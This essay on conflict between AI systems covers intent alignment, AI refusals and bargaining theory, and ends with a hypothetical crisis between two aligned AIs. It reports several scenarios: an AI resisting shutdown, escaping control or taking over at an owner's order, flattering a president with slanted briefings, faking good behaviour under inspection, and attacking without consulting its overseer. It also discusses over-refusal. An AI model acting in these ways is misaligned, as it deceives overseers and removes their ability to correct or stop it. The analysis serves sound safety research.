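Factory farming already kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, and their suffering is a by-product of producing cheap food. Suppose a food company asks its AI to produce chicken more cheaply, and the AI finds that the cheapest method is to breed birds that grow even faster and keep them in even less space. An intent-aligned AI would mention the effect on the birds if it thought the managers might care. If they said they didn't mind, it would design the farms.

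Something similar could happen with software, if some programs can suffer. A company might run billions of copies of a program to test a product, and neither the managers nor the customers would know whether the copies felt anything. Finding out what its overseers want wouldn't help the AI, because they may have no opinion. And since software is so easy to copy, the number of victims could grow much faster than the number of farm animals ever did.

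However, indifference is easier to overcome than cruelty. The food company wants to sell chicken, and would sell meat grown from cells instead if it cost less and tasted the same. An aligned AI might even invent the process. A sadist would not accept a painless substitute. So the amount of by-product suffering that remains after alignment depends largely on whether the painless method is also the cheapest, and whether anyone asks the AIs to look for it. If it costs even slightly more, the animals will be spared only if people are willing to pay the difference.

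### Serving society instead of one overseer

John Nay, who works on AI and law, argued in 2022 that developers should not aim for intent alignment. People have conflicting intentions, so giving each of them a powerful and obedient AI could lead to conflicts that nobody can control. Nay thought AIs should instead learn the values a society reaches through democratic deliberation, and rely on its existing legal and political institutions to resolve disagreements. If developers achieve intent alignment first, the owners of the obedient AIs will have a lot of power and good reason to block any later attempt to make the AIs answer to everyone.

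One reader replied that many researchers focus on intent alignment because they doubt that a very capable AI can be made to pursue any goal without also seeking power for itself. If they are right, it is too early to argue about which goal to give it. Nay answered that this problem affects intent alignment and alignment with society equally. Another reader thought that sufficiently strong intent alignment would include alignment with society, because people who ask for something also mean "and don't disrupt everything else". That is true of most requests, but Nay pointed out that some people want to disrupt the social order.

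A more hopeful reply was that a thoughtful and altruistic team could use an intent-aligned AI to speed up its moral thinking and then act on its conclusions. That could work very well, but it depends on such a team developing the AI before others do.

Aligning AI with law or society has its own drawbacks, since some laws are unjust. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism of various governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was repressive. The Board does not know whether developers intended this, but the refusals in effect apply repressive states' speech laws to people who use the models. Aligning AI with society would also do little for animals, because most societies permit factory farming and animals have no vote.

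### Obedience or independent values

Another option is to give AIs good values of their own, so that they would refuse to help a tyrant and might look for ways to reduce suffering without being asked. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that this would be much harder than making AIs that follow instructions. Developers would have to decide what is good and specify it precisely enough that the AI still does the right thing when it is far more capable than they are. An AI that follows instructions only has to understand what people mean, which language models already do fairly well.

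Mistakes are also easier to correct. Herd compares such an AI to a good employee who, when told to create a European division, shows the boss a plan before committing the whole budget. The AI would check with its overseers before doing anything drastic and would stop when told to. They could also order it to report honestly on its own goals, and use the answers to improve the next version. All this requires AI to take months or years to progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because if it took days, nobody would have time to notice a mistake.

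Commercial pressure is also a reason to expect obedience. One reader pointed out that people who pay for an AI want it to help them, and few would buy one that did whatever was best for humanity instead.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) considered obedience even more likely but harder to achieve. An AI that cares most about completing its latest instruction has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't then complete the instruction. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and the current task third, but admits this feels like a clumsy hack. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, is another problem, because a more obedient AI may also be more willing to obey a stranger who has tricked it.

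Giving an AI its own values doesn't remove the human overseer either, because somebody has to choose the values, and a fanatic could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*. But a developer can publish the values before training so that outsiders can criticise them, whereas outsiders will probably never see a private order to an obedient AI. If the published values turn out to be wrong, though, an AI that sincerely holds them may not want anyone to change them.

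### Orders that an AI should refuse

Developers in 2026 mostly choose something in between, with models that follow most instructions but refuse some. A model that refuses is deliberately not doing what the person instructing it wants, though it may be doing what the company wanted when it trained the model.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They want Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Their reasoning is close to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's: power grabs used to need the cooperation of many people, and if AIs replace those people, the AIs' refusals should provide a similar check. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to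 account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for it.

Claude may refuse only as a conscientious objector. It can openly decline to take part, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist shutdown or retraining. This limits the harm if Claude's judgement is wrong. It also means that Claude should not use sabotage to stop a coup leader who switches to another AI.

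OpenAI relies more on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's aim, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, which consists of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. But the *Model Spec* (October 2025) rules out using OpenAI's models for crimes against humanity, torture, terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. The company presents these limits as its own commitments, which guide how it designs its models and policies.

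One reader of *Claude's new constitution* reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach. An AI with long-term ideals might conclude that it has to escape human control for the greater good, while an AI that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. Herd worries about mixing the two, because if an AI is trained both to obey and to refuse, and can remember its conclusions about how to reconcile them, it's hard to predict what it will eventually do when someone orders it to shut down.

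All these rules depend on the company that writes them. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes to the document, and *Project Almira* asks what would happen after a hostile acquisition or under a chief executive with different moral views. A critic in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a real constitution limits the ruler's power. These criticisms matter most for coups from inside an AI company, where the plotters may be able to train a version of the AI that never refuses.

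Refusals can also interfere with legitimate government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of seeking a veto over how the armed forces operate. Most of us would want an AI to refuse to help a president cancel an election, but it's much less clear that we want a private company to decide which orders from an elected government are legitimate.

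### How often present models refuse

The political scientist Andy Hall tested this in March 2026 in *The Dictatorship Eval*. Hall wrote 138 scenarios in which someone asks for help with a project such as mass surveillance, disinformation or targeting a company's critics, and gave them all to five models. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to ordinary programming jobs on software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant the tested model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

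Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 about a fifth. But on the programming jobs, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 had refused to build a facial recognition system for identifying protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 added a logging function to software that identified critics of the company and gave them worse answers.

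Newer models do better, although the scenarios have changed since March, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. By 20 July 2026 the public leaderboard covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios at nine levels of difficulty. According to *The Alignment Tax*, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 91.3% of the scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7% and Llama 4 Maverick none. When the harmful purpose emerged only over a series of programming requests, Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases and GLM 5.2 in one of 21.

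These scores don't include how often a model refuses legitimate work, so a model that refused everything would get the highest score. They are also a poor guide to what a determined plotter could do, because a plotter needs only one capable and willing model, however the average model behaves. DeepSeek V4 Pro is good at programming and resisted in about one scenario in nine. Hall also points out that testing the public version of a model can't show what someone with special access inside a government or an AI company could get it to do.

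*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) also covers attitudes. Its benchmark includes both short scenarios about what a model would do and questions from 15 psychological questionnaires that other researchers validated on people. Attitudes are probably a weaker guide than conduct, given that GPT-5.4 objected to mass surveillance in one conversation and repaired a social credit system in another.

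### Limits on who may give the orders

If people can't rely on AIs to refuse, they can try to control who gives the orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest ones with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures make it harder for any one person to use the AIs alone, but they slow decisions, and wider access gives thieves and spies more targets.

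Althaus and Baumann would also like to screen people for malevolent traits before they gain great power. Existing tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can cheat. The most dangerous people may have enough self-control to avoid ever being diagnosed. Asking former colleagues might work better, though rivals could abuse that too.

Spreading access widely brings a different danger, which Herd describes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. If many people have obedient AIs that can improve themselves, sooner or later someone may tell theirs to hide, build up its strength and take over. If whoever attacks first wins, even people who would prefer peace have a reason to attack. To use an invented figure, suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of being willing to order a takeover. With fifty people, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 −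 0.98^50, or about 64%.

It is less certain whether that one person could succeed. Readers of Herd's post doubted that attackers would have such a large advantage outside a few areas such as biological weapons. If defence is easier, the other 49 can contain the attacker, and spreading power is much safer than trusting a single ruler. Another reader argued that Herd's scenario contradicts itself, because if the first attack wins, the first group with AGI could stop everyone else from building it, and AGI would not spread. But trying to stop everyone else might be violent enough to start a nuclear war, in which case a decent group might hold back and let someone worse move first.

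After the discussion, Herd thought that humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a handful of governments had obedient AIs. Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will see the danger, agree to stop its spread, share the benefits, and then use their obedient AIs to work out how to build one with good values of its own. They would then have to hand power over to that AI, and Nay predicted that people with obedient AIs would not want to do so.

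## Why would capable AIs fight when all of them lose by it?

Two overseers can want the same thing even if neither wishes anyone harm. Suppose the AIs of two governments both claim a stretch of sea with valuable minerals under it. Fighting over it would destroy ships, computers and perhaps lives. However the fight ended, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that result beforehand and avoiding the destruction. Powell (2006) calls this "the inefficiency puzzle of war". If rational parties always found such a settlement, sufficiently capable AIs would never fight a war that left all of them worse off, whether or not they were aligned with their overseers.

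### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out which settlements both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers damage worth 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A should therefore prefer any share above 50 to fighting, and B should prefer any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals the damage to the two sides added together.

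The range exists even if one side is much stronger. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the range would run from 80 to 100. B would get little or nothing, but it would get no more by fighting.

Fearon assumes that the parties can divide the prize. They usually can, by compensating each other with money or drawing lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Someone who prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half may choose to fight despite the losses. Fearon doubts that many national leaders have had this preference, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an AI might.

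Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the 2022 series, argues that rational parties would fight for only three reasons, apart from some implausible edge cases. They may have private information that they can't or won't share, be unable to commit to a settlement, or fail to coordinate on one of several possible settlements. "Rational" here means that each party does what it expects to be best by its own standards. Real AIs will sometimes fall short of that, and they could also fight because of ordinary mistakes.

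### Hidden strength

If each side thinks itself the stronger, there may be no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. If each believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a fight and will accept no less in a settlement, but two shares of 55 add up to more than 100. With these losses, no settlement is better for both once their estimates of their own chances add up to 120% or more.

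Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has reasons not to. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined the attack.

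War can also happen when both sides agree on who is stronger. Suppose A still has a 60% chance of winning, but B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. A can demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 90, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. If B refuses, they fight and A expects 50. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 90 gives A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. That is better than a certain 70, so A rationally accepts a 40% risk of war for four extra points. Asking B about its cost won't help, because B will say 10 either way.

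An AI's strength in a war may be especially hard to judge. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between AIs and people, and points out that a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. There are no past wars involving AIs to learn from, and AIs may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Two AIs trying to judge each other would face the same difficulties. Goldstein also worries that AIs and people would analyse the same evidence differently, but this worry seems weaker for two AIs with similar training.

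Spite makes agreement harder still. Suppose A and B each value the other's loss at a weight a, so that with a = 0.5 each would give up one point to make the other lose two or more. If A gets a share x, it values the settlement at x − a(100 − x). A fight leaves A with 50 and B with 30 on average, which A values at 50 − 30a. A therefore prefers to settle if x is above (50 + 70a)/(1 + a). The same calculation for B gives an upper limit of (70 + 50a)/(1 + a), so the width of the range is

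20(1 − a)/(1 + a).

At a = 0.5 the range runs from about 56.7 to 63.3, so it is 6.7 points wide instead of 20. Much less optimism is enough to start a war, since the two estimates need to add up to only 107% instead of 120%. At a = 1 the range vanishes, because each side cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, which leaves them no common interest.

If only A is spiteful, the range runs from 56.7 to 70, so the least that A will accept rises by almost seven points. A reputation for spite can therefore help in bargaining, as long as the other side gives way. Clifton's examples of conflict-prone preferences include spite, a taste for risk and a refusal to forgive. AIs might become spiteful if training rewards them for doing better than their opponents.

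### Promises that nobody can enforce

A and B may know everything about each other and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a fight would set each of them back 10. A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% of the time if B did. A surprise attack is therefore worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so under any division of the 100, at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a fight in which neither had the advantage of surprise.

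Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes war by itself. Europe's leaders put great value on striking first in 1914, but their countries had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. More plausibly, the temptation narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems harder to solve. It might be enough to cause war between AIs if one could disable the other's computers in a surprise attack and leave it unable to retaliate.

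A change in power can also make a promise worthless. Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and a war this year would settle both. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now but will have a 90% chance next year. B loses 10 by fighting in either year, whoever wins. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can demand all of next year's prize, whatever it promised earlier, because B would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, B ends up with only 100, so B attacks now.

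A and B would both do better if A could bind itself to give B, say, 140 of the 200. A would keep 60, which is more than the 50 it expects from a war this year. But next year A will have no reason to keep the promise, so B may attack now even if it doesn't fear an attack from A. As Fearon explains, a declining power may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

Goldstein thinks AI development could produce unusually large and fast shifts in power, particularly if AIs improve themselves. When power shifts gradually, the parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain, but a sudden shift leaves no time for that. They also can't easily compromise over the right to self-improve, because an AI allowed to improve itself a little becomes a little more powerful. Goldstein is writing about AIs and people, but two AIs that improve at different speeds would have the same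 problem.

### Programs that read each other

AIs might be able to bind themselves more firmly than governments can, because a programmer can write a promise into software and let others read it. The most useful promises are conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to.

The standard example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 each. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit programs that read each other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each.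 If one player submits anything different, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and a pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium.

Checking for identical code is too fragile for practical use, because renaming one variable would make two equally cooperative programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates without proof that the other will too.

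When the program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reasoning looks circular, since each copy has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why it works. Roughly, if one can prove that "if X has a proof, then X is true", one can also prove X. Let X be "both copies cooperate". If X had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. By the theorem, X therefore has a proof, and the copies find it.

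The same logic can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If their proof searches are long enough, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous, because X is now "both copies defect". So even a programmer who can read both programs may misjudge how they will interact.

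Simulation is an alternative to proof. A program devised by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two copies of this program meet, each simulates the other, which runs its own simulation, and so on. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last simulated program cooperates, so the one simulating it does too, and so on back to the start.

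Whether agents can use each other's code in practice is less clear. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received their opponents' code. The three best programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models are better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed. Newer models would probably do better, but predicting what a powerful AI would do in a crisis is much harder than predicting ten moves of a short program.

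Some evidence suggests that openness helps when agents can make use of it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found more cooperation in simulated prisoner's dilemmas when programs had more information about each other. Glass held a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English, in which Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy would do after reading its opponent's. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. But Glass also notes that if two strategies both amount to "share only if the other would share with me", both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes, so reading the strategies doesn't settle which will happen.

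Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible. In their alternative, each agent proposes only its own next action, sees the others' proposals, and accepts or rejects the combined plan. If every agent accepts, the plan is binding. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes. This is much simpler, but it still needs something that can force the agents to carry out the plan.

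### Commitment races

The ability to commit also creates a new danger, because two AIs may commit to incompatible demands. Suppose they have to divide 100, and each can commit to demanding either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight, and each loses 100.

Let q be the probability an AI assigns to the other AI demanding 40. Demanding 60 then brings it 60q − 100(1 − q) on average, and demanding 40 brings it 50q + 40(1 − q). It should therefore demand 60 only if q is greater than 14/15, or about 93%.

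An AI can make the other almost certain to give way by committing to 60 first and proving it, since the other must then choose between getting 40 and losing 100. Both AIs therefore have a reason to hurry, despite the risk of a fight. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, they fight, though each may have had good reason to think it would be first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to a game of Chicken in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both throw it out at once.

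Making fights less destructive can make them more likely. If fighting left each AI with 20, demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever q was above two thirds.

The AIs needn't be greedy either. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can use at most 60. B follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and concludes that they should get 50 each. A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. Both rules are respectable, but together the AIs demand 112.5 units, and each sees the other's demand as bullying. If they made their commitments irreversible years before they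 met, neither can give way.

Clever AIs might see this coming and still not wait until they know more. Kokotajlo argues that they would benefit as a group if they all waited, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least. An AI might even avoid finding out about its rival, because if it learns that the rival has already committed, its best response may be to give in. People rarely make irreversible threats, partly because they can't easily bind themselves to carry them out, whereas an AI might only have to change its own code.

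Kokotajlo doesn't claim that such disasters are likely by default, and isn't certain that the problem is big. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each AI avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

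AIs could reduce the danger by committing to a fallback in case their commitments clash. Clifton suggests a series of commitments, each to try another way of bargaining if the previous ones turn out to be incompatible. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, could also limit the damage. But an AI has to adopt such a fallback before it makes an irreversible demand, and the race gives it a reason not to take the time.

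### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Private information may be easier to solve. If parties can prove how strong they are, the strongest have a reason to do so. The next strongest then do the same to avoid being mistaken for weaker parties. This continues until everyone treats silence as a sign of weakness, so the ability to disclose is enough to bring the information out.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which war can break out because a country can't safely prove its strength. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors checking the army would learn which. The first country won't attack either place while it has to guess, because a wrong guess loses more than a right one gains. After an inspection it would know where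 to attack, so the rival keeps inspectors out even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer to settle, and a strong rival goes to war instead.

The solution is to disclose the information only if the other side has committed to using it for the settlement and not for an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when parties can make such conditional commitments, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each party at least what that party could expect if all the others did their best to punish it. These outcomes include efficient settlements, in which no party could do better without another doing worse.

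In the proof, each party chooses a device that checks which devices the others have chosen. If the devices all match the agreed set, every party discloses its information and carries out the agreed settlement. If one party chooses a different device, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that party. Since the settlement gives each party at least as much as it could get under punishment, no party gains by deviating.

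The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose false information and that everyone's commitments are visible and binding. The parties must also start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding, and be able to base their actions on a shared random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an ideal standard and say that no present AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

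Even under ideal conditions, the theorem proves only that good equilibria exist. Very unequal and wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria, as long as each party gets at least its minimum. The parties still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for, and in a commitment race they fail to do so.

The devices in the proof have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's program, because they cooperate only with an exact set of devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation method into a program that checks whether the others disclose their information and keep to the settlement. This program can cooperate with programs unlike itself, but a deviator can exploit it with a small probability.

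Sharing source code may also reveal secrets its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other completely, but they could report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### Could advanced AIs inspect each other?

AIs might have a great advantage over human governments in avoiding conflict. An AI could let rivals study copies of it until they were satisfied that they understood its intentions, which no president can do. Two AIs could also make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton takes these reasons for optimism seriously, but gives several reasons why AIs might still fight.

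Early on, competition may leave AIs too little time to become transparent. If an AI spends a month building a successor that others can inspect, and a rival spends that month gaining power, the first AI may fall dangerously far behind. Each would prefer that both spend the month on transparency, but neither wants to do it alone.

AIs may also become dangerous before they can inspect each other. An AI could be good enough at hacking or designing weapons to start a terrible war, yet no better than people at proving its intentions. Progress so far is consistent with that order. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during a security exercise in 2026, but AI models can't yet give each other reliable proof of what they would do in a dispute.

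The third problem might never go away. A very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that the only way to find out is to simulate it, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Greater intelligence might not help much, because each side would be trying to understand something as complicated as itself. But the parties don't need to know everything about each other to reach a settlement. If each side would lose 10 by fighting over a prize worth 100, the range of settlements both prefer to fighting is 20 points wide, and even rough estimates might be enough to find one. Limits on computation matter most when this range is already narrow.

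A partial improvement could make things worse. Clifton notes that if AIs become better at making credible commitments, they may make more threats, and the losses from the threats they carry out could outweigh the benefits of more reliable promises. Becoming perfectly transparent later also doesn't undo incompatible demands that AIs have already locked in.

Finally, an AI that receives a copy of another has to know that the copy is genuine. The other side could hand over a peaceful version and keep a more aggressive one in charge of its weapons. Even a true copy might recognise that it is in a simulation and behave well until the inspection is over. The inspecting AI would need evidence about the computers that actually control the weapons, any other copies elsewhere, and changes made after the inspection. A trusted third party could run those computers and vouch for them, but rivals might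 not agree on one. Showing the real system could also be dangerous, because a rival could search it for weaknesses. More advanced AIs would probably be better at detecting deception, but they would also be better at deceiving, and nobody knows which ability would improve faster.

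## How could aligned AIs start a conflict that none of their overseers wanted?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in the 2022 series that aligned AIs could start wars that no overseer wanted, sometimes even with an overseer's permission. Intent alignment does provide a safeguard against wars that leave everyone worse off, because an aligned AI can ask its overseer before it attacks, and few overseers would agree to such a war.

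### Why permission isn't enough

The series calls a conflict unendorsed if it results from a sequence of decisions that none of the overseers would approve after suitable reflection. This refers to what they would have approved when they deployed their AIs, rather than what they approve once a crisis has begun.

Suppose an overseer builds an AI that can't make conditional commitments, and the AI later meets a similar one in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The AI asks its overseer what to do and explains that defecting is better whatever the other side does. The overseer approves, and is right to, given what this AI can do. Both AIs defect. If both overseers had built AIs that could commit to cooperating on the condition that the other was bound to do the same, the AIs could have cooperated and both sides would have done better. The mistake was to build the AI without this ability, and it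 was too late to correct that by the time the AI asked for permission to defect.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) similarly write in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, but that agents better at cooperating would not have been in one in the first place.

The definition looks back to deployment, so it also covers wars that overseers approve because months of dealing with their AIs have changed their values for the worse. But a war doesn't count as unendorsed if even one overseer would still want it after reflection, however much the victims hate it.

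### Two things have to go wrong

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni set out the argument as a fault tree, an engineer's diagram of which faults must combine to cause an accident. Two faults must combine for aligned AIs to start a conflict that none of their overseers wanted. First, an AI must either lack an ability it needs to avoid the conflict or misunderstand what its overseer wants. Second, consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the conflict.

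The AIs may lack a safe way to prove their strength, a way to make binding promises, or good judgement about when to make them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that two AIs can lock in incompatible demands simply because each needs time to verify what the other has committed to.

An AI can misjudge how bad its overseer thinks a particular war would be, or how its overseer would want to approach a difficult negotiation, such as whether to make an irreversible demand before learning more. Clifton notes that people's preferences are especially hard to infer from how they treat rivals, because their behaviour also depends on what they believe about the rivals. A president who orders a blockade may hate compromise, or may just think the other side is bluffing. An AI that wrongly infers a hatred of compromise may keep fighting after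 it learns that the other side was not bluffing. An AI could also copy people's mistakes, such as assuming that whatever the other side gains must be their own loss.

A fast and unfamiliar crisis makes an AI more likely to make a serious mistake of this kind and also makes its overseer harder to consult, so one can't estimate the risk of both faults occurring together by multiplying their separate probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is badly mistaken in 10% of crises and consultation fails in 10%. If the two are independent, both happen in only 1% of crises. But if consultation fails in 60% of the crises in which the AI is badly mistaken, both happen in 6%.

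### A crisis between two aligned AIs

The series gives six reasons why consulting the overseers might not help. The overseers may be dead or out of reach. There may be no time to ask them. Their values may have become corrupted. The AI may be too confident that it already knows the answer. The overseers may have given up all control to make a commitment credible. Or the AI's design may leave them no good option. An imaginary crisis between two coastal states, Arden and Brell, shows how these problems could combine.

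In January, both states buy AIs to run their patrol drones and coastal missile batteries. The engineers offer a version that could make conditional commitments and let outsiders verify them, but it would take six more months. Neither government wants to wait while the other arms itself, so both take the simpler version. Soon their defences depend on it, and neither government dares to replace it because that would leave the coast unprotected for weeks. This leaves the AIs permanently unable to make binding agreements, though nobody decided that they should be.

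During the spring, Arden's president gets daily briefings from her AI. She rates highest the ones that dwell on Brell's insults, so the AI writes more of them, and she gradually comes to see any concession as a humiliation.

It's very hard to say how common this would be. In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, an essay about protecting people's thinking from their struggles for power, two people gave very different odds that human deliberation goes badly wrong, for example because people pick up bad ideas and ask their AIs to lock them in. One reader put the chance at well over 50%. The person who replied guessed 10% for failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, plus another 10% for harder ones, and saw the ability to lock in a poor view as the main source of the first 10%. Both guesses are about a broader question, humanity's long-term future, so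 they are little help in judging the case of one president over one spring.

Suppose Brell announces that its AI will sink any ship from Arden that crosses a certain line. Arden knows that Brell's defence minister is cautious and would probably call off the attack, so the minister gives up his power to do so in order to make the threat credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to AI. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was similarly meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders.

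This is a problem for anyone who relies on consultation as a safeguard. If an AI always checks with its overseer before acting, its threats and promises are only as firm as the overseer's resolve. If the minister wants a threat that he can't withdraw, an aligned AI may warn him against it, but to do what he wants, it would have to carry out the threat without asking him again.

One night in August, a survey ship from Arden loses its engine and drifts across the line. Brell's AI sinks it with a missile. Arden's AI detects the launch and concludes that Arden's coastal batteries may be the next target. It has about four minutes to fire them before they could be destroyed, but waking the president takes nine. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* warns that aligned AIs would act on their overseers' conflicting wishes too quickly for any existing human process to settle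 the dispute.

An officer on duty might not have helped. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Hammond and colleagues cite this case as a warning about automated commitments and add that people working with an algorithm may defer to it too readily. Consulting a person helps only if they have enough time and information to disagree.

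Arden's AI also thinks it knows what the president would say, because she ordered a strike in all forty of its training exercises. But nobody dies in an exercise, and she might well have hesitated in a real crisis. The AI could be just as wrong about its opponent. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent may become catastrophically overconfident if it has trained against too few kinds of opponent. Confident that it has judged both the president and its opponent correctly, Arden's AI destroys Brell's command centre, killing the minister and everyone else with authority over Brell's AI.

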